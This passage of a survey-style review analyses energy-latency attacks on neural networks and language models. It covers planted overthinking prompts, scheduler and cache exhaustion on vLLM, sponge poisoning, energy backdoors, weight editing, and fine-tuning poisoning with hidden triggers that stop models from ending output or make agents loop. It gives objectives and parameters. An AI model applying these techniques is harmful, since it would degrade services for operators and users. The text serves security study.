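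Liu and colleagues tested a version of OverThink that does not depend on the user's question. Responses averaged 11,301 tokens on GPT-5, more than with any version of ReasoningBomb on that model, and 10,754 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On DeepSeek-R1 they averaged only 1,067, not much more than the 791 for factual questions. Qwen3-32B averaged 2,555 tokens, but the longest and shortest of three responses to the same prompt typically differed by about 4,500. Liu and colleagues sent the text directly to the models, so they did not measure how often a search tool would retrieve a planted page.

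Agents can multiply the computation a task requires because they add the result of each tool call to the model's input and run the model again. If a task starts with 2,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, twenty runs process 230,000 tokens, although a server that keeps its intermediate results can avoid recomputing most of them. A tool description that leads to unnecessary calls can therefore increase computation even if every response is short, and limiting the length of each response doesn't limit the number of calls.

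Zhang and colleagues list two other attacks on agents. LeechHijack adds the attacker's own computing tasks to an agent's work while the output still looks normal. CORBA spreads self-replicating prompts among agents that exchange messages, so that the agents keep each other busy.

### Why a long response may not delay other users

A long response uses more computation, but whether it delays anybody else depends on how the server shares its hardware. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that gives all eight GPUs to one request at a time, in order of arrival. If a share *p* of the requests is malicious and each takes *k* times as long as a harmless one, malicious requests occupy this share of the server's time:

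$$\frac{pk}{pk+1-p}$$

When 10 per cent of requests were malicious and each response was limited to 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took up 64.3 per cent of the server's time, which corresponds to *k* ≈ 16. The server completed 4.28 harmless requests per minute instead of 8.52.

Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching. The GPU generates one token for each of, say, 16 requests in a single step, and as soon as one request finishes, a waiting request takes its place. If a step takes 35 milliseconds, a 10,000-token response occupies its place for 350 seconds, while a 100-token response finishes in 3.5 seconds and makes room for another. Under the older method, static batching, all 16 places would stay closed to new requests until the longest response finished.

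Wang, Fan and colleagues measured how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one GPU with 16 places and used LoopLLM, an attack that drives a model into repetition. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of the requests were malicious, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token. Each later token took about 7 per cent longer, because every step had to read more stored data from the GPU's memory.

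They also derive a limit on the average extra wait for a first token. One malicious request adds at most the time needed to process its prompt, divided by the number of places. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds, however long the response becomes. But they assume that the server has free memory and spare places, and long responses can use up both. If each malicious request takes 350 seconds to answer, an attacker who sends one every 22 seconds keeps all 16 places occupied.

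### Pressure on the scheduler and shared memory

Memory may run out before the places do. The key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, grows with every token of every running request. For a model with 36 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and 2 bytes per number, one token needs

$$2\times36\times8\times128\times2=147{,}456\ \text{bytes}$$

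where the first 2 counts the key and the value. If 27 gigabytes remain after the server has loaded the weights, the cache has room for about 183,000 tokens. Six responses of 30,000 tokens would nearly fill it.

As the cache fills up, the scheduler, which selects the requests the serving program runs, may delay or evict requests. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If 50 blocks of memory are free and the first request in the queue needs 60, a second request that needs only 5 must still wait. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the scheduler evicts the most recently admitted one. Recent versions of vLLM discard the evicted request's stored results and later recompute them from the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

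Wang, Fan and colleagues designed Fill and Squeeze to exploit both rules. The attacker first fills the cache with requests that have long outputs, then switches to shorter ones just large enough to cause repeated evictions. The attacker pauses when the cache is full, since the scheduler might otherwise evict the attacker's own requests. The attacker estimates how full the cache is by measuring the time between tokens in a streamed response, which rises as the cache fills.

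The table shows the average time, in seconds, that harmless users waited for the first token on vLLM. ExtendAttack makes a model perform needless decoding steps in its reasoning. Fill and Squeeze can use plain requests for long text or ExtendAttack prompts.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain text | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
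| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Well-timed requests did far more harm than output length alone on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. In a further test of the separate steps on Qwen3-8B, long requests without timing raised the wait to 3.57 seconds, short requests alone had no effect, and the full attack raised the wait to 12.12 seconds. At assumed token prices, the Fill and Squeeze runs in the table cost the attacker between $0.42 and $0.95 each.

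However, the results do not support the paper's broader claim that attacks on output length are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack multiplied the wait by about 81 on Gemma3-12B and 166 on the DeepSeek model, where it did more harm than Fill and Squeeze with plain text. It also caused hundreds or thousands of evictions on each model, so its long outputs evidently filled the cache without relying on timing. On SGLang, LoopLLM or ExtendAttack outdid Fill and Squeeze on two of the three models, sometimes only slightly. SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so requests that allow long outputs exhaust its memory budget sooner. Continuous batching therefore protects other users until memory runs out, and long outputs can exhaust it.

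An attacker has to send more to overload a larger server. When Wang, Fan and colleagues spread the model over four GPUs instead of two and kept the attack strength fixed, waiting times fell sharply, and with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked. The attack also requires something closer to grey-box than black-box access, because the program that estimates memory use has to be trained on the same model and type of GPU as the target's.

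While the server has spare slots and memory, most of the delay falls on the person who sent the long request, who is an innocent user if the attack relies on planted text. Once the cache is full, everyone in the same queue waits, including people with short questions, and if the scheduler evicts a request, its sender may see the answer stop halfway.

The evidence for delays to other users comes from simulations and test servers. Liu and colleagues sent puzzles to commercial models, but they counted the tokens in the responses they received. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not attack a public service. On an industry partner's production system, they only tested how well token timing reveals memory use. Their estimates fell in the correct one of ten ranges in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the risk to live services with the launch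 of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when heavy traffic and computationally intensive reasoning exhausted computing capacity. The cause was ordinary demand rather than an attack, and their source is a post on Binance Square, a cryptocurrency exchange's social platform.

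## Training-stage attacks with full control

The attacks described so far work through inputs and leave the model unchanged. An attacker with access to the model before deployment can instead change its weights so that ordinary inputs from users take more energy or time to process. The attacker then needs no access to the running service.

A company might get such a model from a contractor, because training in-house is too expensive, or download one that somebody else has trained. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks that hide behaviour in a model, describes the loss of control over training as the drawback of this convenience.

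### What full control means

The distinction between full and partial control comes from backdoor research. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts attacks on image and video classifiers by how much of the training the attacker controls. The energy-latency survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues uses the two terms in much the same way.

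Guo and colleagues explain the difference between full and partial control with three characters. Under full control, the attacker, Eve, trains the model that Bob wants. She can alter the training images, change their labels, choose the training settings and replace the loss function. Under partial control, Alice trains the model, and Eve can only slip altered images, perhaps with wrong labels, into the data that Alice collects. Eve may know which loss function Alice uses, but she can't change it.

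The attacker's control also limits what a defender can check. A defender who trains the model can search the training data for altered images. If the attacker trains it, the defender can test the finished model and perhaps inspect its activations, but can't see what happened during training, even if the defender supplied the data.

Some attackers edit the weights of a finished model. Guo and colleagues mention such attacks but leave them out of their review. They treat weight editing as an additional capability in one passage and as a form of full control in another. The energy-latency survey also counts it as full control. "Full control" therefore covers attackers with rather different powers. For example, someone who downloads a public model and uploads an altered copy has all the weights but had no part in the training.

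### Rewarding dense activations

In Cinà and colleagues' main scenario for sponge poisoning, the victim sends training data to a contractor, who is the attacker, perhaps with a description of the network and a minimum accuracy. The victim tests the returned model on images the contractor has never seen and deploys it if it is accurate enough. The attacker therefore has to raise the model's energy use while keeping its accuracy high.

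Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that minimise the loss over the training set *D*. The attacker subtracts a second term for a small subset *P* of the training pictures:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathrm{loss}(x,y,w)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,w)$$

*E* approximates the number of non-zero activations across all layers, and λ sets its weight. Because the program minimises the whole expression, subtracting *E* rewards dense activations. The survey prints the term with a plus sign, which would penalise them. Cinà and colleagues use the plus sign to reduce the energy use of an already poisoned model.

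The attacker again replaces the exact count of non-zero activations with a smooth substitute. Each activation *a* contributes

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma}$$

to *E*. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 as 0.5, and one of 0.1 as 0.99. As with the hyperbolic tangent in the attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, the optimiser mostly raises small positive activations, which tends to lift some zeros as well.

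The smooth count matters more here than it did for altered images. When Cinà and colleagues used the norm from *Sponge Examples* as the added term, training mostly made activations larger without making more of them non-zero. On VGG16, trained to classify photographs of celebrities, energy use fell by about a quarter and accuracy dropped from 77.1 to 18.9 per cent. Rewarding large activations also works against weight decay, a standard training method that keeps weights small so that the network doesn't fit its training data too closely. The smooth count avoids this conflict because it includes small activations too.

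Training starts from random weights and passes through the data 100 times. For a picture outside *P*, the program makes the usual update. For a picture in *P*, it also computes the gradient of *E* and makes the update

$$w\;\leftarrow\; w-\eta\,\big(\nabla\mathrm{loss}-\lambda\nabla E\big)$$

where η is the size of the step. The extra gradient at most roughly doubles the work for these pictures, so poisoning costs little more than honest training.

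The attacker must choose σ and λ carefully. If σ is too large, the substitute poorly approximates the number of non-zero values. If σ is too small, the curve becomes almost a step, and the gradient is close to zero nearly everywhere. Increasing λ raises energy use but eventually harms accuracy. Cinà and colleagues tried many values on 100 validation images per dataset and kept the pair that raised energy use most while accuracy stayed close to normal.

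### Energy and accuracy after poisoning

The tests used ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and VGG16, with about 138 million. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). CelebA has no natural classes for this task, so the researchers made eight from three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. The energy ratio in the table is the simulated energy with zero-skipping divided by the energy without it, which is the *r* in the ceiling 1/*r*. The results are for a *P* of 5 per cent and the larger values of λ, which range from 2.5 to 10.

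| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.6% | 0.749 → 0.915 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.6% | 0.689 → 0.889 | 1.29 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 94.0% | 0.767 → 0.955 | 1.25 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% → 90.9% | 0.708 → 0.948 | 1.34 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.7% | 0.673 → 0.975 | 1.45 |
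| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.6% | 0.627 → 0.978 | 1.56 |

On CelebA, the clean VGG16 saved 37.3 per cent of the energy by skipping zeros, and the poisoned one saved only 2.2 per cent. Poisoning therefore removed 94 per cent of the saving, close to the most that an attack on this bottleneck can remove. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost about two-thirds of its saving. With λ = 1, the factors ranged from 1.12 to 1.54.

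These results come from a simulated chip and depend heavily on the setup. In the rerun by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the increase for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.6 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, and on CelebA it rose. Cinà and colleagues suspect it rose because a network with more active neurons can work with smaller weights, which makes its output change more smoothly from one picture to the next. A victim who checks only accuracy would have no reason to reject the CelebA models.

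The victim could also set a limit on energy use, but the attacker would then lower λ until the model just meets it. A tight limit is hard to choose because the ratio differs between clean networks, and the victim would have to train the network honestly to know what ratio to expect.

The extra non-zero activations come mainly from ReLU and from max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region. Convolutions rarely output an exact zero even in a clean network, so an attack can add few non-zero activations there. In some ReLU layers of the poisoned networks, every activation was non-zero.

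### Does sponge poisoning need full control?

"Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning" and the survey disagree about how much control the attack needs. The paper claims that a few updates are enough, and its results give this some support, since raising *P* from 5 to 15 per cent of the data changed the factors in the table by less than 0.02.

An attack that changes the loss for even a small share of the pictures requires access to the training program, which Guo and colleagues classify as full control. Somebody who contributes pictures to a public collection can choose their content and perhaps their labels, but can't make the trainer subtract λ*E* from the loss. Cinà and colleagues recognise this limit and leave for future work the case of an attacker who has only a few training samples and can't tamper with the learning algorithm.

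Even at 5 per cent, the attacker has to act throughout training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the program processed them in batches of 512. If 5 per cent refers to whole updates, the attacker changes about 490 of them over the 100 passes through the data. If it refers to pictures spread evenly over the batches, about 26 pictures in every batch carry the extra term.

Attacks on federated learning are difficult to classify because a malicious participant can change the loss on their own device but not on anyone else's. Each participant trains on their own device and sends an update to a server, which averages the updates. The scheme of Guo and colleagues does not cover this attacker because their overview excludes federated learning. With 20 equal participants, one malicious participant's update would have a weight of 5 per cent in every round, so its total influence might resemble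 that of the tested attack. However, the experiments trained a single model in a single program, without averaging or a server that might limit or reject unusual updates. The attacker would also need to find good values for σ and λ without running the whole training process repeatedly.

The experiments therefore required full control, while partial control describes a setting that the designers had in mind but did not simulate. The difference may matter little to a defender who receives the finished model. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) treats outsourced and federated training alike, because in both cases the defender has to assume no control over the training. Gu and colleagues do not separate full from partial control in their catalogue, which puts training data, backdoors and weights in one group.

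### A backdoor that raises energy use

Sponge poisoning raises energy use on every input, so an operator can notice it before deployment by comparing the model with a clean one. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tried to confine the increase to pictures with a hidden trigger. Their trigger is a faint brightness gradient that the attacker adds to the whole picture.

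The attacker looks for weights that maximise

$$E(\text{triggered})-\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{loss}(\text{clean})+\mathrm{loss}(\text{triggered})\big]-\lambda_2\,E(\text{clean})$$

where *E* is the share of active neurons, estimated with the same smooth count as in sponge poisoning. The goals conflict. A clean picture of a cat and the same picture with a faint ramp are nearly identical, yet the network should give both the same label while producing many more non-zero activations for one of them.

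To make this easier, the attacker trains in two phases. In the first, called backdoor injection, the attacker adds the trigger to less than 5 per cent of the training pictures and labels them with a temporary extra class. A network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 learns an eleventh class, "trigger", and has to develop internal features that separate triggered pictures from clean ones. The training objective already includes the energy terms in this phase. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues rejected the simpler option of adding a term that pushes the features of triggered and clean pictures apart, because it might push a triggered picture of a cat towards the features of another class, such as lorries.

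In the second phase, called backdoor stealthiness, the attacker deletes the extra class, restores the original labels and continues training with the energy terms in place. The network learns to classify a cat image with the trigger as a cat again, but should keep the denser activations. The table gives the results on the same simulator, with the energy ratio as a percentage. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

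| Network and dataset | Energy ratio: clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Accuracy in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.59% | 86.29% | 87.30% | 94.49%, 94.36%, 92.64% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.80% | 87.81% | 89.00% | 72.90%, 68.02%, 66.14% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 81.42% | 81.99% | 83.13% | 94.35%, 93.15%, 91.97% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.73% | 82.31% | 83.23% | 72.66%, 69.39%, 60.66% |

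Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe the attack as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The trigger raised the backdoored network's energy use by only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. In three of the four cases, the backdoored network used more energy than the clean model even on inputs without the trigger, and for MobileNet-V2 on Tiny ImageNet this difference made up nearly two-thirds of the total increase over the clean model. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on inputs without the trigger also fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, which a victim with a minimum accuracy requirement might well notice.

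The published results don't show how a clean network responds to triggered pictures. A smooth ramp could by itself change the share of non-zero activations, much as flat surfaces do, so it's unclear how much of the small difference comes from the backdoor.

An attacker who uses a trigger also has to get pictures containing it to the model after deployment, which sponge poisoning does not require. This is also necessary in an inference-stage attack, but with a trigger the attacker does not have to optimise each picture.

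According to the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in networks with early exits in 2024, using a small patch or simulated rain as the trigger. They added a term to the training objective that makes the exits uncertain when the trigger is present, so that inference continues to later layers. The survey classifies this as full control because the attacker changes the training objective. If real rain activated such a backdoor, a car's vision system would slow down in bad weather without the attacker having to supply the trigger.

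### Editing a model after training

An attacker who has a trained model can raise its energy use without retraining it. In *The SkipSponge attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) do this by changing the model's parameters directly, using only a few data samples. They present this as the first sponge attack to work this way.

SkipSponge changes biases, the constants that a layer adds to its values before ReLU. If batch normalisation has a recorded mean of 0 and a standard deviation and scale of 1, the threshold formula implies that a value stays non-zero after ReLU when it exceeds −β, where β is the bias. If the values follow a normal distribution, half of them stay non-zero when β is 0, 69 per cent when it is raised to 0.5 and 84 per cent when it is raised to 1. The later layers then receive values unlike those in training, so large changes to the biases can make the network's predictions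 worse.

According to the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the attacker selects layers with ReLU, changes their biases in stages and records how far accuracy falls. The attacker then keeps the values that best balance extra energy against lost accuracy. The attacker uses the data samples to measure these effects, so a few may be enough. The survey's main table lists tests on image classifiers and on GANs, which are networks that generate images.

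SkipSponge and sponge poisoning have the same maximum effect on energy use, because both remove zeros from the activations. Unlike sponge poisoning, SkipSponge does not require control of the training. A contractor who can already change the loss has little need for SkipSponge, but someone who redistributes a downloaded model could use it to alter the biases and upload the copy under a plausible name. The survey classifies the attacker as having full control, which is accurate for access to the weights but overstates their influence on the training.

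### Poisoned models on phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a poisoned model drains a real battery, which a simulated chip can't show. They used two phones, one with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and one with the older Snapdragon 845. They poisoned MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two networks designed for phones, using 25 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. An app then classified pictures continuously for 100 rounds, with the phone in flight mode and the screen at its dimmest.

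They report that the poisoned models used noticeably more battery on the newer chip, but the results on the older one were inconclusive. They infer that processors with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable, since an attack can undo more of their energy savings.

Wang and colleagues' own current and voltage readings only weakly support this claim. The last column of the table shows the energy, calculated as average power multiplied by running time. These figures exclude the first ten rounds, which they recorded separately because the newer chip slows down as it gets hot.

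| Chip and network | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Energy from power × time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 (λ = 20) | 16% → 21% | 14,100 J → 14,390 J (+2%) |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 (λ = 10) | 16% → 20% | 11,320 J → 11,210 J (−1%) |
| 845, MobileNetV3 (λ = 20) | 16% → 18% | 4,900 J → 4,880 J (−0.4%) |
| 845, MobileNetV2 (λ = 10) | 14% → 16% | 3,920 J → 3,960 J (+1%) |

For MobileNetV3 on the newer chip, the battery gauge suggests that energy use rose by 31 per cent, but the power and time readings suggest 2 per cent. The poisoned model drew 12 per cent more power but finished 9 per cent sooner, whereas a latency attack should make it slower. A cooler phone could produce the same pattern, because its chip can run at a higher clock frequency. The battery gauge moves in whole percentage points, so an error of one point on a reading of 16 is about 6 per cent, and the paper does not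 report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

It is also unclear whether the phones had the savings from skipping zeros that the attack is meant to remove. Wang and colleagues cite a Samsung chip as evidence that mobile processors skip zeros, but that chip runs faster when many of the weights are zero. Sponge poisoning makes zero activations nonzero, and the paper does not establish that either Qualcomm chip skips zero activations. On the simulator, poisoning raised the energy ratio of MobileNetV2 to about 0.98 at high values of λ. The survey cites the phone tests as showing that sponge poisoning works in the real world, but the tests do not establish this.

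## Training-stage attacks with partial control

Under partial control, the attacker supplies training samples, but the victim chooses the loss function and the number of passes through the data. The attacker therefore can't add the extra loss term that sponge poisoning and the energy backdoor need, and can influence what the model learns only through the victim's ordinary training on the altered samples.

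The victim may also inspect the training data. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues conclude that an attacker with partial control must therefore make poisoned samples closely resemble clean ones, whereas an attacker with full control can train on any data because nobody else will inspect it. If the attack is a backdoor, the finished model must also have normal accuracy and energy use on inputs without the trigger.

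### EfficFrog

*The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents EfficFrog, the only partial-control attack on inference in the survey. EfficFrog is designed to slow down early-exit networks only on pictures that contain a trigger. Training data has no label for how much computation a picture should need, so EfficFrog uses the same target as DeepSloth, the uniform distribution.

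The attacker first optimises the trigger *r*, a small patch, on a clean network whose weights stay fixed:

$$\min_{r}\;\lambda_1\max(\lVert r\rVert-\varepsilon,\,0)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}d_i\,\lVert F_i(x+r)-u\rVert_2$$

The first term penalises a trigger that exceeds the size limit ε. In the second term, *F<sub>i</sub>* is the list of probabilities at exit *i*, *u* is the uniform distribution and *N* is the number of exits, including the final one. The weight *d<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the network that lies beyond exit *i*. In a network of five equal blocks, the exit after block 1 has a weight of 0.8 and the exit after block 4 has a weight of 0.2. Early exits have the largest weights because a picture that leaves at the first exit never reaches the others.

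The attacker then fixes the trigger and trains the weights *w*:

$$\min_{w}\;\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{loss}\big(F_i(x),y\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}d_i\,\lVert F_i(x+r)-u\rVert_2$$

The first sum trains every exit to label clean pictures correctly, which also keeps the exits confident enough for the network to stop early. The second sum makes the exits uncertain when the trigger is present. It leaves out the final exit, so the network can still reach a label after running every block, but no term trains it to label triggered pictures correctly.

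Chen and colleagues added the trigger to 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the training inputs. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with two ways of training the exits and 16 confidence thresholds, for a total of 576 settings. They compared the results with those of BadNets, an older backdoor that makes a network give a wrong label. The table shows how many blocks CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger went through on average.

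| Network | BadNets, 5% | EfficFrog, 5% | EfficFrog, 10% | EfficFrog, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1.02 | 3.42 | 3.92 | 4.10 |
| MobileNet | 1.01 | 2.92 | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| ResNet56 | 1.06 | 4.04 | 4.39 | 4.48 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the averages for EfficFrog ranged from 3.25 to 4.56 blocks.

Chen and colleagues report that efficiency fell by a factor of more than three. That fits the comparison with BadNets, but this baseline makes EfficFrog's effect look larger, because BadNets makes the network confidently wrong and triggered images exit almost immediately. Clean networks used more blocks, on average 1.38 for VGG19, 1.22 for MobileNet and 1.80 for ResNet56. EfficFrog raised the number of blocks to 2.2 to 2.5 times the clean average at the lowest poisoning rate and 2.5 to 3.1 times at the highest.

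The effect also depends on the operator's confidence threshold. On triggered pictures, the highest probability at an exit was mostly between 0.9 and 1 in the clean networks and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the backdoored ones. A backdoored network with a threshold of 0.5 therefore passes most triggered pictures to later blocks, but many would still leave early at 0.2, the lowest threshold that Chen and colleagues tried.

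Optimising the trigger contributed less than training the weights. With 5 per cent poisoning, triggered images went through 3.12 blocks on VGG19 when the patch was arbitrary, compared with 3.42 when it was optimised. On MobileNet, the figures were 2.18 and 2.92. The number of poisoned images mattered more than optimising the trigger. When the attacker used only 100 triggered images, or 0.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, the number of blocks rose by 17 to 30 per cent.

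### Why EfficFrog needs full control

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues classify EfficFrog as a partial-control attack, but they classify a similar early-exit backdoor, which Huang and colleagues tested on small photographs and traffic signs, as full control. By their account, EfficFrog's attacker adds the trigger to the accessible part of the training data and changes the labels, while Huang and colleagues also change the training objective.

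Chen and colleagues' stated threat model does not support this distinction. They assume that the attacker can "manipulate the entire model training process", as a company that trains models for others could. They also mention victims who download a trained model from an untrusted source.

EfficFrog trains the early exits towards a uniform distribution on triggered pictures but exempts the final exit. An attacker who only contributes pictures can't do this, because a label applies to the whole network. They could put the trigger on many pictures and label them at random, which would push all the exits towards uniform probabilities. But the network's predictions on triggered pictures would then be no better than chance, and anyone who checked the samples would find most of the labels wrong.

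The two training objectives are also nearly the same. Huang and colleagues maximise the entropy at the exits when the trigger is present. With ten classes, entropy is highest when each class has a probability of 0.1, which is EfficFrog's target distribution. If anything, EfficFrog requires more access, because its attacker computes the trigger from the gradients of a clean network, whereas Huang and colleagues choose a patch or simulated rain in advance.

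Both attacks therefore belong under full control. Moving EfficFrog there would leave the survey with no partial-control attacks on inference. An attack on language models is a better example, but the survey's main table does not include it.

### Teaching a language model not to stop

Companies often adapt a language model to their needs by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of questions and answers. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined how a poisoned sample in such a set can affect output length.

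Researchers sent 125 ordinary requests for long output, such as repeating a word or counting up to a large number, to seven models. The average response stayed below 2,000 tokens, even when the request called for far more. They suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets that each contained one long repetitive answer. The longer that answer was, the longer the model's responses to repetition requests became, but its responses to other requests for long text did not change.

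Gao and colleagues carried out the attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload data but not access the weights or change the algorithm. The service required at least ten samples, so they used nine clean ones and one that paired a request for repetition with an answer as long as the model could produce. Fine-tuning passed through the set five times and cost less than a dollar. They then tested each model on 100 repetition requests with different words and numbers.

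| Model | Ten clean samples | Nine clean, one poisoned | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 584 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 28.0 |

Every response ran to the output limit. The models repeated the word in the request regardless of how many repetitions were requested, so a request for a few repetitions could take as much computation as a request for thousands. On two collections of ordinary questions, the length and quality of the answers hardly changed.

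Other kinds of long answer worked less well. Even when the test repeated the request from the fine-tuning set, a single poisoned sample with a long article led to outputs averaging 1,433 tokens, and one with program code led to an average of only 157. With three or five poisoned samples out of ten, counting and a recursive letter pattern also reached the limit, but articles and code still did not. The model seems to learn a simple rule it can apply indefinitely, rather than a general tendency to write long answers.

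This experiment comes much closer to partial control than EfficFrog, because OpenAI trained the model with its own program and loss. Still, the attacker uploads the whole dataset and starts the fine-tuning, which a contributor to someone else's dataset cannot do. The poisoned sample is also one of only ten, and if the nine clean answers had 300 tokens each, the poisoned answer would make up about 86 per cent of all the answer tokens. The result therefore gives little indication of what one such sample would do among 10,000 others.

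A victim who inspected the data would also find the poisoned sample, since an answer that repeats one word for 16,384 tokens is hard to overlook in a set of ten. In a large dataset, they could find it by sorting the answers by length.

The length limit that motivated the attack applied to the chat models of 2024. Reasoning models now produce well over 10,000 tokens for a short puzzle without any poisoning, so an attacker who only wants long responses has less reason to tamper with the training data. Poisoning still lets the attacker control when long responses occur, particularly if the trigger is hidden.

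### Hidden triggers and longer reasoning

Gao and colleagues also built versions with a hidden trigger, a short phrase that can accompany any question. They present these as attacks by somebody who publishes a model and therefore has full control over its fine-tuning. They poisoned 1 per cent of Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned four open models on it.

One version keeps the normal loss and changes only the data. Its poisoned answers consist of a short repetition, recursion or count, without the EOS token. The other version adds a term to the loss for poisoned samples:

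$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\mathrm{EOS})$$

Here 𝓛<sub>text</sub> is the usual next-token prediction loss, *K* is the number of tokens, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of ending at position *i*. Because of the logarithm, lowering this probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps pushing it down even when it is already small.

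The table gives the average number of tokens in response to ordinary questions with the trigger added.

| Model | No poisoning | Normal answers without EOS | Repetition without EOS | Extra loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

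Removing the EOS token was not enough on the three LLaMA models. A repetitive answer made the responses 33 to 77 times as long as without poisoning, and the extra loss term made them 102 to 131 times as long. Without the trigger, responses from the models trained with the extra term averaged between 133 and 164 tokens, and their quality scores fell by at most 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so a test on ordinary questions would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

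The extra loss term needs full control. The repetitive answers are harder to classify, because the attacker does not change the loss but must be able to remove the EOS token. Fine-tuning programs usually add that token to each answer automatically, so a contributor who supplies only text could not omit it. If the contributor can supply tokenized data, the attack fits partial control. Short poisoned answers are also less conspicuous than the 16,384-token sample, and the effect levelled off once the repetitive answers exceeded about 5 tokens.

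The same trigger can also stall agents. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of a programming dataset, two models wrote a program with an endless loop every time the trigger appeared. The model stops after a few lines, so the endless computation takes place in the program that runs the code. Agents that operate a computer learned to issue a command that waits for a very long time. They did so in 90 to 100 per cent of triggered cases, but this required a poisoning rate of 20 per cent. The command blocks the agent but uses hardly any energy.

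More recent backdoors target the reasoning phase. Zhang and colleagues class two attacks from 2025, BadReasoner and BadThink, as overthinking. Both use a trigger to make a reasoning model think for longer than necessary, but the extra text still relates to the task and the model still stops normally. The attacks on EOS instead leave the model running until it reaches a limit.

That difference matters for partial control because a poisoned sample for overthinking can contain a relevant but needlessly long chain of reasoning that ends in the correct answer, so it need not look broken. Datasets for reasoning models already contain many long chains, so sorting by length would also turn up clean samples. An inspector would have to judge whether a problem needed so much reasoning, or notice that the long chains tend to occur with the same phrase.

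### Raising the cost of training

The other partial-control attack in the survey, published by Chen and Li in 2023, targets companies that train models for customers in the cloud. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the attacker replaces part of the training data with hard-to-learn samples, so the network needs more passes through the data to reach the desired accuracy. Chen and Li tested the attack on image classifiers with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

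To make the poisoned samples, the attacker alters pictures until a model's predictions for them are close to uniform, the same target that DeepSloth uses. With ten classes, a picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The poisoned pictures therefore keep the average loss high, and the network has to learn more complicated features to reduce it. The victim's own loss function produces this effect, so the attacker needs no access to the training program. Of the survey's six training-stage attacks, this one best fits the definition of partial control.

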